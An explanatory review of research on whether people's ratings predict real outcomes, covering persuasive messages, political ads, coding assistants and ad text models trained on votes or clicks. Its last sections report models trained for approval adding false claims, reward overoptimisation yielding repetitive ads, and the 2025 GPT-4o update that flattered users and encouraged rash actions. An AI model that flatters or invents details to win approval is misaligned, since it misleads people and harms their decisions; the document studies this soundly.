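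The actual effects are usually small, so some of the mismatches must come from errors in measuring them. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story, and found small average differences in persuasion. They also cite an earlier collection of 206 estimates in which the median correlation between such a choice and persuasion was 0.11.

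If two messages differ by that much, an experiment with 50 people per message will rank them correctly about 87% of the time. If raters agree with such experiments on 58% of pairs, then by the earlier formula for two imperfect measures, they would be picking the truly better message in about 61% of pairs. Noise in the experiments therefore explains only a little of the raters' low accuracy, unless the real differences were much smaller.

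Three replies to O'Keefe appeared the same year. Cappella argued that perceived effectiveness is a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Noar, Barker and Yzer emphasised that studies measure perceived effectiveness in very different ways, and called for more research. Davis and Duke cited successful public health campaigns as support for using ratings to plan such campaigns.

Defenders of ratings also rely on correlations. Dillard, Weber and Vail combined 40 results in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007). After correcting for measurement error, they found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. Noar and colleagues later pooled six studies that followed people over time after they saw tobacco education messages. People's ratings correlated on average at 0.26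 with their intentions to quit and 0.20 with their quitting behaviour.

The bell-curve formula converts a correlation of 0.41 into a match rate of 63% for pairs of people. If two people rate a message differently, the one who gives the higher rating will also have the more favourable attitude 63% of the time. This rate is not directly comparable with O'Keefe's 58%.

### A correlation about people, not messages

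O'Keefe answered in 2019 that these correlations have no bearing on which message to choose. People who rate a message highly may well be more persuaded by it than people who don't. But campaign planners need to know whether messages with higher average ratings persuade more people. That is a separate correlation, and it can even have the opposite sign.

*Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* (O'Keefe, 2024) illustrates the problem with an invented experiment in which twelve people each read one of three messages. The experiment measures how absorbed people are in a story, but O'Keefe notes that the same numbers could represent other measures, so the table presents them as ratings.

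| Message | Each reader's rating and persuasion score | Average rating | Average persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 and 48, 66 and 58, 76 and 68, 86 and 78 | 71 | 63 |
| B | 40 and 40, 62 and 62, 72 and 72, 94 and 94 | 67 | 67 |
| C | 78 and 86, 68 and 76, 58 and 66, 48 and 56 | 63 | 71 |

Across the twelve readers, the correlation between rating and persuasion is 0.90. But of the three messages, A has the highest average rating and persuades people least, while C has the lowest and persuades them most, so a campaign that chose by average rating would run the least persuasive message.

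This is possible because readers differ far more than messages do. Ratings of message B alone run from 40 to 94, while the three messages' average ratings are only eight points apart. Differences between messages make up about 5% of the variation in ratings, so the correlation of 0.90 almost entirely reflects differences between readers. If the persuasion averages of A and C were swapped, so that ratings picked the best message, the correlation would rise to 1.00, but 0.90 already looks like excellent support for ratings.

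Real readers probably differ in a way that produces this pattern. O'Keefe suggests that a smoker who has already set a date for quitting will find an anti-smoking ad convincing, while a committed smoker will find the same ad silly. If the first smoker then quits and the second doesn't, ratings will correlate with quitting even if the ad had no effect on either. Several earlier studies found that smokers who had tried to quit before, or who smoked less, tended to rate anti-smoking messages higher, which fits this explanation.

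Other researchers have asked whether a high rating leads to persuasion or results from it. The statistical models in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (Dillard, Shen and Vail, 2007) supported the view that ratings lead to persuasion. Zhao, Delahanty and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived message effectiveness and campaign-targeted beliefs*, found evidence of influence in both directions in research on youth tobacco prevention. But even if judging a message favourably helps persuade the person who judges it, that doesn't show that the higher-rated of two messages will persuade more people.

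O'Keefe's argument shows that the defenders used the wrong evidence, but their conclusion could still be true. As he says, finding out whether the two correlations differ in practice requires data on messages.

### Evidence about the messages themselves

Bigsby, Cappella and Seitz came close to the right comparison in 2013. They showed each participant four anti-smoking ads, chosen at random from a set of 100, and then asked about intentions to quit. Average ratings from a group predicted individuals' intentions. Because the ratings were group averages, one smoker's readiness to quit can't explain both the rating and the outcome. O'Keefe objects that the design can't compare single ads because each person saw four before answering. This seems too strict. The ads were assigned at random, so if people who saw highly rated ads had stronger intentions afterwards, the ads are the most likely reason.

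In a 2021 randomised trial, 1,514 American teenagers watched either a group of real vaping-prevention ads or a group of neutral videos about vaping, in three weekly sessions. They rated how much the videos put them off vaping on a five-point scale, and the ads averaged 3.89 against 2.91 for the neutral videos. A week after the last session, the teenagers who had seen the ads were also less open to vaping, averaging 2.18 on a four-point scale against 2.36 for the others.

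A campaign usually has to choose between two serious attempts, which is harder. The trial included ads about damage to health and ads about addiction. Teenagers rated the health ads higher (3.99 against 3.80). Those who saw the health ads ended up slightly less open to vaping (2.16 against 2.21), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The ratings may still have ranked the health and addiction ads correctly. Measured in standard deviations, the real ads' lead over the neutral videos was about five times as large in ratings (0.89) as in openness to vaping (0.17). The health ads led the addiction ads by 0.21 in ratings, and a fifth of that is 0.04, close to the 0.05 that the trial found for openness to vaping. But detecting a difference of 0.05 reliably would take about 6,300 teenagers in each group. Most studies of message ratings are far too small to show whether the higher-rated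 of two good messages works better.

The wording of the question mattered too. The real ads scored 0.89 standard deviations higher than the neutral videos when teenagers were asked about being put off vaping, but only 0.34 higher when they were asked whether each video was attention-grabbing, informative, convincing and so on. This fits the suspicion that asking ad raters which text is more "attractive" loses some information about clicks. However, some of the difference is to be expected, because a neutral video about farming nicotine was unlikely to discourage vaping.

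Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used ratings to shortlist public health messages. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes two preliminary studies in which people rated the persuasiveness of many short messages, and several scored significantly higher than a control message. The researchers then showed four messages to separate groups. All four increased intentions to follow public health guidelines compared with no message, but across three studies none consistently did better than a standard public health message. An appeal to reciprocity seemed to do better at first, but showed no significant advantage when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later. Only people in the preliminary studies could compare messages, as the ad raters could.

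Surveys can still be useful if they ask people about their own attitudes or intentions. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) examined 317 studies of 22 kinds of message choice. Messages' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. A campaign can therefore show each message to a separate, randomly chosen group, ask people what they plan to do, and run the message whose group has the strongest intentions.

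People's statements about their own plans are no more objective than ratings, but participants in this design don't have to judge a message or work out what caused their opinion. Researchers instead measure the message's effect by comparing random groups. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* describes experiments that took this approach with AI-written arguments. The researchers measured attitudes to policies directly because, as they note, making people view a message more positively doesn't necessarily change their attitudes.

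### Political messages

Political campaigns pay consultants to judge what will persuade voters. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested that judgement with 172 messages about 21 issues. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), the messages came from sources such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. One message, from a group that wants to legalise marijuana, cited a Gallup poll in which 66% of people supported legalisation.

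To measure the messages' effects, the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read either messages about three issues or no messages, then asked for their opinions on the issues, yielding 67,215 observations. Next, 1,524 political practitioners made 22,763 predictions about the effects, and 21,247 members of the public made 63,442.

Practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance. Although 91% of the practitioners said they were directly involved in developing messages, neither long experience nor expertise on the issue made a meaningful difference to their accuracy. Members of the public overestimated the power of messages in general. After accounting for this, Broockman and colleagues found that practitioners were not meaningfully better than the public. Overestimating every message by the same amount doesn't change their order, so it doesn't matter to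 someone who only has to choose one.

Random error in the measured effects may hide some of the forecasters' skill, as it can with click counts. If the observations were spread evenly over the messages and a control group for each issue, each message had about 350. With samples of that size and no adjustment for people's prior opinions, two messages that truly differed by a twentieth of a standard deviation in opinion would be ranked correctly only about 75% of the time. A perfect forecaster would therefore score about 75% on such pairs, which is still far from "barely better than chance".

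Political messages do differ in how well they work, so a lack of variation doesn't explain why the practitioners struggled. In experiments with ads from American campaigns in 2018 and 2020, the spread in the ads' true effects was roughly half the average effect. In the 2018 races, the average ad changed vote choice by 2.3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.5. An ad one standard deviation above the average therefore changed vote choice by 3.8 points, and an ad one standard deviation below it by 0.8 points.

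Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, reports Broockman's view that such differences between ads are large but hard to predict, even from obvious features such as whether an ad is positive or negative. Practitioners also disagreed with one another, unlike the A/B testing professionals in Dooskin's study, who often agreed and made the same mistakes. If the political practitioners' errors are mostly independent, averaging many forecasts could be noticeably better than relying on one consultant's opinion. But Stafford suspects they share an error. Campaign staff tend to be younger and much more political than the voters they need to win over, and may assume that what works on them will work on everyone.

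These people were predicting other people's reactions, so their failure doesn't directly show that preferences are useless for prediction. Someone can dislike a message and still expect it to work. But asking practitioners which message they like would give them even less reason to think about undecided voters, and probably wouldn't make them more accurate.

Forecasters have done better in some other studies. *Politicizing mask-wearing* compared forecasts by 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople with the results for seven messages that encouraged people to wear masks. The forecasts were correlated with the results, and both groups of experts were more accurate than laypeople, though all three groups overestimated the effects. Forecasters predicted larger effects on Democrats than on Republicans, but the messages had little effect on Democrats.

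Academics and practitioners were also more accurate than the public in 14,076 forecasts about interventions with aims such as reducing support for partisan violence. Practitioners were better at identifying the most effective interventions, while academics were less likely to predict that ineffective ones would work. Complete interventions may differ more from one another than short messages on the same issue do, which would make them easier to rank.

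*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) analysed predictions by 640 professional behavioural scientists in five studies. The scientists were consistently no more accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that behavioural interventions have no effect, and were often less accurate.

The scientists may still be good at choosing between interventions, even though they lost to that rule. Suppose two interventions raise vaccination by one and two percentage points, and a scientist predicts six and nine. The scientist is off by five and seven points, and the rule by only one and two. But the scientist has picked the better intervention, while the rule can't pick either because it predicts zero for both. Studies that score how accurately people predict effect sizes can therefore make them look worse at choosing than they are.

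### Programming assistants

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether programmers, who can try a suggestion and see whether it runs, know which AI assistant helps them. The 243 participants, mostly computer science students, each had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as possible. One group worked without AI. The others had a chat assistant or an autocomplete tool that suggested code as they typed, using one of several models that are now very old.

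The researchers compared time per task with three signs of preference: how often people accepted autocomplete suggestions, how often they copied code from chat answers, and how helpful they rated the assistant afterwards, out of ten. Here are the results for the three models available as both autocomplete and chat.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied | Helpfulness rating |
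|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds less | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds more | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |

The changes are relative to an average of 400 seconds without AI. CodeLlama-34b saved programmers much more time than the smaller CodeLlama model, yet they accepted its suggestions less often, copied less of its code and rated it less helpful. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance.

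The evidence for that conclusion is weak. All three signs of preference put two of the three pairs of models in the same order as the time saved. The exception is the pair of CodeLlama models, whose acceptance rates (5% and 9%) did not differ significantly. There is much stronger evidence that people accepted suggestions from CodeLlama-34b only a third as often as those from GPT-3.5, although the two saved similar amounts of time. Participants also rated chat assistants as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed similarly with both.

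Participants' comments suggest why they disliked CodeLlama-34b. Among autocomplete users who answered a question about improvements, 54% complained that CodeLlama-34b lacked context, compared with 32% for the smaller model and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some of its suggestions were irrelevant or in the wrong programming language. As a chat assistant, it took about ten seconds to answer, twice as long as the others. The delay annoyed people but had no significant effect on their performance.

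Accepting a code suggestion is more like a click than a considered rating. It takes one key press, and programmers often accept code just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore also checked whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Code from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b remained more often than code from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the time savings. At least for these three models, checking after a minute gave a useful signal where acceptance alone had been misleading.

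People can misjudge even their own speed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 16 developers did 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or banned for each task. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers estimated afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is hardly relevant to current ones. The mistaken estimates still matter because the developers were experts judging their own work and didn't have to imagine an unfamiliar audience.

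### Social media feeds

On social media, the same person can be both the rater and the user. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm selected for users with those the users would have seen in chronological order, then asked the users about both.

The algorithm favoured emotional tweets and tweets hostile to political opponents, which users said made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it chose. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility in the feed, but also risked showing people more of their own side's views.

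The users were judging tweets from their own feeds, so guessing at strangers' tastes and missing the context of a search, which could explain the gap between ad raters and searchers, cannot apply here. Impulse, as in the potato chip example, is a more plausible explanation here than it was for near-identical ads, because political anger is much more tempting than a small difference between ads. However, the audit does not give a match rate for pairs of tweets, and the ranking also depends on how well Twitter predicted engagement.

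### Television commercials that sold more

The best-known example of ratings predicting behaviour also comes from advertising, but it involves television commercials and sales rather than search ads and clicks. The Advertising Research Foundation, an American industry body, wanted to know which methods of testing commercials before broadcast worked. Haley and Baldinger reported the results in *The ARF Copy Research Validity Project* (1991). The project used five pairs of commercials, and in each pair one was already known to have sold more. Of the many measures compared, how much viewers liked a commercial was among the best at identifying the one that sold more.

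This is a direct comparison of ratings with sales, which the AdParaphrase study lacks. Liking may have predicted sales because the pairs had clear winners and because two commercials can differ in story, music and humour as well as words. Television viewers also aren't looking for something to buy, so a commercial they enjoy is more likely to keep their attention.

But with only five pairs, a measure with no predictive value would pick at least four of the winners 19% of the time, and all five about 3% of the time. When a project compares dozens of measures, a few will probably do that well by luck, and the best performer will look better than it is. The result justifies testing liking again on many more commercials, but it is weak evidence for trusting liking over a sales test.

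The last column of the table gives a percentage only where the research supports one.

| Setting | Rating or judgment | Outcome | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive messages, 151 pairs | Perceived persuasiveness | Measured persuasion | 58% |
| Vaping-prevention ads and neutral videos | How much they discouraged vaping | Openness to vaping | Same direction |
| COVID-19 messages | Perceived persuasiveness | Intention to follow guidelines | No consistent gain over a standard message |
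| Political messages, 172 | Forecasts by practitioners and the public | Change in opinion | Barely better than chance |
| Coding assistants, three models | Helpfulness rating | Time per task | Two of three pairs |
| Political tweets | Users' stated preferences | Selection by predicted engagement | Users did not prefer the selected tweets |
| Television commercials, five pairs | Liking | Sales | Among the best measures tested |

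## What happens when text is optimised for one signal and measured on another?

Optimising text for one signal usually improves that signal, but it can improve or worsen other measures. When Murakami and colleagues trained a model on raters' votes, raters strongly favoured its ads, but most were too long to run. When they had a model write ads to suit raters' tastes, the ads got fewer clicks but more conversions. Models trained on clicks do get more clicks, though their developers have published little about sales.

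A trained model can write texts unlike any that raters or users have judged, and its training does not push it to meet requirements that the training signal leaves out.

### Training on raters' preferences

Murakami and colleagues collected a second set of votes for training. For each comparison, they asked ten people which of two rewrites of an original ad, each by a different model, was more attractive. They used most of the 8,721 comparisons to train two open language models, CALM3-22B and Swallow-70B. Each model first learned to turn less popular texts into more popular ones by imitating examples, and was then trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

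DPO makes preferred texts more likely without training a separate reward model. It begins with a frozen copy of the language model, called the reference. For each comparison, it calculates the probability of the winning text and of the losing text, both under the model in training (*P*) and under the reference (*P*₀). It then calculates a loss, which training tries to reduce. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, who applied DPO to clicks, give the formula, which can be written as

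loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(*P*(winner)/*P*₀(winner)) − ln(*P*(loser)/*P*₀(loser))])

where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*) is the curve from the Bradley–Terry model. Each logarithm shows how far training has raised or lowered a text's probability, and β times that logarithm acts as the text's score. The loss is therefore small when the winner's score is well above the loser's.

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's. The bracket becomes ln 2 + ln 2 = 1.39. With a β of 0.1, σ rises to 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63. Over thousands of comparisons, such adjustments train the model to produce whatever the winners tend to have in common.

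Raters then judged whether each new ad meant the same as the original and, if it did, whether it was attractive. The attractiveness pass rate is the share of these same-meaning ads that a majority of raters judged attractive. The table gives the results for CALM3-22B, along with the average length in characters.

| How the model wrote | Same meaning | Attractive | Attractive and within 30 characters | Average length |
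|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 74.0% | 23.0% | 12.8% | 27.5 |
| Prompt with tips | 74.0% | 42.6% | 23.0% | 30.7 |
| Prompt with tips and 20 examples | 85.0% | 38.8% | 31.2% | 27.0 |
| After imitation training | 90.5% | 31.5% | 29.3% | 24.1 |
| After imitation training and DPO | 70.5% | 84.4% | 8.5% | 42.3 |

DPO was very effective at making ads attractive to raters, but the average ad was 12 characters over the limit, and only one in ten of the attractive ones would fit. It also made the model less faithful to the original ads. Multiplying the columns together gives the share of texts that kept their meaning, appealed to most raters and were short enough to run, which was 9% for the plain prompt, 27% for the same model just before DPO and 6% after it. Swallow-70B had the same problem. Its attractiveness pass rate rose from 15.5% with a plain prompt to 71.2% after DPO, but only 8.0%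 of its faithful texts were both attractive and within the limit.

The training data explain why this could happen. Raters favour longer ads, but the rewrites in the dataset had already passed a 30-character filter, so the DPO model could learn from the votes that longer was better without ever being trained on a text that was too long. It then wrote ads that exceeded the limit, and the raters, who had no instruction to mark down long texts, still favoured longer ones. The limit was set by the ad platform and was not reflected in the votes.

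The share of texts with brackets fell during DPO, from 48.5% to 37.0%, even though brackets were the feature most strongly linked to raters' votes. A list of features that raters like may therefore not predict what a model will learn. Length may have been easier to increase in every ad.

GPT-4o did better on the practical test with only a prompt and no training on the votes. The prompt gave it three tips based on the raters' preferences: use brackets, use the full 30 characters and make the text more fluent. It kept the meaning in 95.5% of its texts, and 34.6% of those were both attractive and short enough. That share was the highest of any method and above the crowdworkers' 22.3%.

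### Fewer clicks and more conversions

Murakami and colleagues then ran a live test on Google Ads with two companies, one in fitness and one in education. They compared each company's existing ads with versions whose headlines GPT-4 had rewritten from a prompt with the same three tips and 20 examples. They did not test the DPO model's ads. Each ad had 15 headlines and three descriptions, and the descriptions stayed the same.

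The results below set the existing ads at 100. Conversions per appearance combine the click-through rate (CTR) and the conversion rate (CVR).

| Test | CTR | CVR | Conversions per appearance | Cost per click | Cost per conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness, two weeks | 91.5 | 141.4 | 129.4 | 110.7 | 79.4 |
| Education, two weeks | 77.7 | 249.0 | 200.0 | 100.5 | 40.4 |
| Education, one month | 93.4 | 138.9 | 127.3 | 90.6 | 65.3 |

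In all three tests, CTR fell and CVR rose. The paper's discussion reports statistical significance only for the fitness ads' gains in CVR and in conversions per appearance, both at the 1% level. It gives no counts of clicks or conversions. The education company's CVR gain shrank from 149% in the two-week test to 39% in the longer one, as one would expect if the first figure was based on very few conversions.

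An advertiser judging these ads by clicks would have rejected them, even though each conversion (a sale or sign-up) cost 21% to 60% less than before. If this pattern is real, raters' preferences could predict conversions better than they predict clicks, so a low match rate between raters and clicks doesn't prove that those preferences are useless to advertisers.

The rewritten headlines may have raised CVR partly by making the ads clearer, which can put off people who would have clicked and left. Losing those people can't add conversions, so it would explain only part of the reported rise. If the fitness ads had lost 8.5% of their clicks without losing any customers, CVR would have risen to 109, not 141. The same calculation gives 129 and 107 for the two education tests, compared with reported figures of 249 and 139. So if the gains are real, the new headlines must also have attracted customers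 who would have ignored the old ones, or made visitors more likely to sign up once they arrived.

A paraphrase seems unlikely to screen visitors, because GPT-4 had instructions not to add or remove information. The new headlines couldn't include a price missing from the old ones. They could only make an existing detail more prominent, for instance by putting "For Corporations" in brackets.

Google's system may also have shown the two groups of ads to somewhat different people. Cost per click rose by 11% in the fitness test and fell by 9% in the longer education test, which could mean that the new ads were competing for different searches. If so, some of the change in CVR would come from the difference in audience.

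The test is also weaker evidence about preference than it seems, because raters would not necessarily have preferred the rewritten ads. In the earlier experiment, only 37.8% of the faithful texts that GPT-4o wrote from the same kind of prompt passed the attractiveness test. Raters would probably have liked many of GPT-4's headlines in the live test no better than the originals. A more direct test would run both ads from pairs in which a large majority of raters preferred one, then count clicks and conversions for each.

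### Training on clicks at Meta

Jiang and colleagues took the opposite approach for Facebook, training a model on past clicks. Their model, AdLlama, works inside a tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of an ad.

AdLlama began as Llama 2 Chat, an old 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to imitate ads rewritten by people and by a larger model. Jiang and colleagues first fitted a reward model to their pairs of higher- and lower-CTR ads. A model they trained to predict each ad's CTR directly was worse at ordering similar texts. The reward model picked the higher-CTR ad in about 57% of pairs it had not seen. Random variation in the click counts must account for some of its errors.

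They then used reinforcement learning to make AdLlama write ads that the reward model scored highly. The training maximised the average of

reward − β × (distance from the starting model) − α × (length)

The first term, the reward, is the reward model's score for the ad. The second term penalises the model for moving too far from its original way of writing, and the third penalises long texts. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long, much as the DPO model did when trained on raters' votes.

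The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024. The researchers randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model it was built from. They compared each advertiser's CTR across all the ads it created during the test to get an immediate response, such as a click or a purchase. Advertisers with AdLlama had a CTR 6.7% higher, equivalent to a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Comparing total clicks and appearances without adjusting for differences between advertisers gives a gain of about 13%.

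These figures measure the effect of giving advertisers a better tool, not just the effect of better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their ads, though no more ads overall. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions, which would make it a rough measure of preference that rose along with clicks. But Facebook's delivery system favours the best-performing version, so having more versions to choose from could raise CTR even if the average text were no better.

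Jiang and colleagues describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but that return depends on conversions, and they report no conversion results. If the extra clicks came from less interested people and the share of clicks leading to a purchase fell by just over 6%, the benefit to advertisers would disappear. Clicks and conversions can move in opposite directions, as they did with the fitness ads.

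Human judgment still played a part in training AdLlama. After a certain number of training steps, the reward model's scores kept rising while the ads became repetitive or irrelevant, which the researchers attribute to overoptimisation. They used a small set of human preference labels and a second reward model, trained on different data, to help choose which saved version of the model to use. People can easily spot a repetitive ad, even if they may be poor at telling which of two sensible ads will get more clicks.

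### Clicks from a live experiment at Alibaba

Meta's click data came from ads that its system was already optimising. The tool that supplied the text pairs automatically looks for the most engaging version, so it may have shown the two texts to different mixes of users. If it showed one text mainly to people who click a lot, the reward model would attribute their extra clicks to the wording. Using the same picture and targeting settings for both texts doesn't remove this problem.

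Chen and colleagues, at Alibaba's shopping platform, avoided a mismatch between the training signal and the measured outcome by collecting new click data for training. They had a language model write five titles for each of 200,000 products, and for two weeks they showed users these titles and the existing human-written one with equal probability. Whenever a new title got a higher CTR than the human-written one, they used the two as a DPO training pair.

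Even with randomisation, many titles won by chance because most products had few views. Titles from an early model trained on 50,000 such pairs beat the human title for only 42.1% of products. In a separate check, a model trained on products with at most 100 views ordered new pairs correctly 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for one trained on products with more than 500 views.

The researchers therefore gave a pair more weight if the winner's lead in CTR was large compared with those of the product's other titles. They also ran an identical experiment on other users, and halved the weight if the two titles did not finish in the same order. They tested the resulting model on a million new products, against human-written titles and several simpler methods.

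| Method | Products for which the new title had the higher CTR | Change in overall CTR |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating the best title for each product | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO with weighted pairs | 60.2% | +4.76% |

A fluent model with no click data did clearly worse than human sellers, and the same click data helped much more when the model learned from losing titles as well as winning ones. After Alibaba extended the system to all of its traffic in late 2024, CTR rose by 1.11%, less than a quarter of the gain in the test. Even a large randomised trial may therefore overestimate the effect of full deployment.

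Revenue per thousand appearances rose by 1.02%. This is the study's closest measure of value, but it adds little to the click results if advertisers pay by the click, because more clicks then bring in more revenue. Chen and colleagues do not report whether shoppers bought more or which titles people preferred. They describe the human-written titles as stuffed with keywords and the new ones as concise, so training on clicks doesn't always lead to longer text.

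### Training on predicted clicks at Baidu

Baidu's researchers trained a model on predicted clicks and then measured real ones, which shows how much of a predicted gain survives. In Min, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompting to Alignment*, the texts are suggested searches in the company's AI assistant. A small model learned from 14 days of click logs to estimate the chance that a user would click each suggestion. For a list of suggestions with estimated chances *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one click is

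1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

if clicks are independent. Three suggestions with a 5% chance each give 14.3%. The researchers generated many lists for each search, used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as DPO pairs, and repeated the process with the improved model until the scores levelled off. They then ran a seven-day A/B test against the starting model.

| Type of suggestion | Predicted gain in CTR | Real gain in CTR |
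|---|---|---|
| Three follow-up searches | 120% | 63% |
| About eight ways to refine a piece of writing | 56% | 24% |
| One hint in the search box | 78% | 42% |

The real gains were large, but only about half the predicted gains. Min and colleagues explain that the predictor was trained on clicks on the starting model's suggestions, so its predictions were inaccurate for suggestions with much higher click rates. The model was also trained to maximise the predictor's scores, which would favour suggestions whose appeal the predictor overestimated. For models that had changed little, the predicted and real gains were close.

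Comparing methods by predicted click-through rate (pCTR) is seriously flawed when one of them was trained on the same predictor's scores, because that method has an unfair advantage. For the follow-up searches, DPO trained on the predictor's scores raised pCTR by 104%, while DPO trained on raw clicks lowered it by 0.5%. Some of that difference may well be a real improvement, since raw clicks are noisy and the predictor's scores smooth out the noise.

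In separate quality ratings, training on predicted click-through rate (pCTR) also made the suggestions more relevant to the user's search, but they overlapped more with one another. Near-copies of an appealing suggestion can all have a high pCTR while giving the user less choice. The researchers used a larger language model to filter out the duplicates. Without this filter, pCTR was slightly higher, but the overlap was much worse.

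The predictor favoured longer suggestions too, so Min and colleagues paired high- and low-scoring lists of similar length to give DPO less chance to learn that longer was better. Length was therefore a problem in training on both raters' votes and clicks. A penalty, a filter or matched pairs can limit it, but developers have to notice the unwanted trait first, and length is much easier to notice than a misleading claim.

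Min and colleagues also report a gap between what their annotators preferred and what users clicked. As evidence, they say that training on human-written examples did no better than showing the model a few examples in its prompt. This held for the follow-up searches and the search-box hint, but for the writing suggestions the trained model's predicted click rate was about 25% higher. They did not ask annotators to choose between suggestions with known real click rates, so the study does not measure how often annotators' choices matched users' clicks.

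### Winning approval with false claims

Training a model to please an audience can also reward false statements if the audience can't check them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another language model, playing 20 different people, chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most of these simulated people preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people gave for their choices.

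The trained models usually became more popular. After the second kind of training, for example, Llama's sales pitches beat the untrained model's 55.9% of the time. The paper's abstract describes such gains as increases in sales, votes and engagement, but they are win rates in simulated choices, so the method is closer to training on preferences than on outcomes.

El and Zou also used GPT-4o to look for harmful content, such as misrepresentation in the sales pitches. They report that harmful content became more common in nine out of ten cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one pitch, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. In a post about a bombing, the reported death toll of at least 78 became 80.

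The percentages in the abstract make the problem sound larger and more uniform than it was. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by 14%, but only from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%. With one pitch for each of the 1,024 test products, that would be about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The abstract also pairs this 14% with a gain in popularity from a different training run, and does something similar for elections. The strongest evidence is from Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts to 49. In Llama's posts, however, it fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Training for approval clearly can increase false claims, but it did not always do so in these experiments.

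In 925 comparisons, human participants were asked which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's description over the untrained model's 56.2% of the time, almost the same rate as the simulated audience. This supports using simulated people to predict stated preferences, at least for this task. It provides no evidence about real purchases, or about how buyers would react to discovering a false claim, such as the one that the watch case was silicone.

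False claims may have helped in this experiment because the simulated audience saw only the messages, not the product descriptions or news articles behind them. An invented detail could therefore win votes with no risk of losing any. Ad raters and people deciding whether to click are in much the same position. Conversions are a slightly better check, and returns or complaints are better still, because by then the buyer has seen the product.

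As a partial safeguard, Murakami and colleagues separately checked whether each new ad meant the same as the original. DPO reduced the share that passed from 90.5% to 70.5%. The other 29.5% were not necessarily false, because an ad can also fail by leaving something out. But a developer who looked only at attractiveness would have missed the drop.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

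The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. How much of the flattery came from the thumbs data is uncertain, because the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

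These ratings came from users judging answers to their own questions. The users had the full context and knew what they wanted, so their ratings avoid many of the problems with paid ad raters. But they could still approve of an answer that was bad for them, as someone might when a chatbot endorses a rash decision.

A live A/B test before the release did not catch the problem. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but an A/B test can't reveal harm that none of its measures record. The measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so the test partly checked the model against the same signal used to train it.

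Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery then, and it released the update because users had responded positively. It later called this the wrong decision. As with AdLlama's repetitive ads, a few people reading the output noticed something that the metrics did not show, but in this case the company relied on the metrics.

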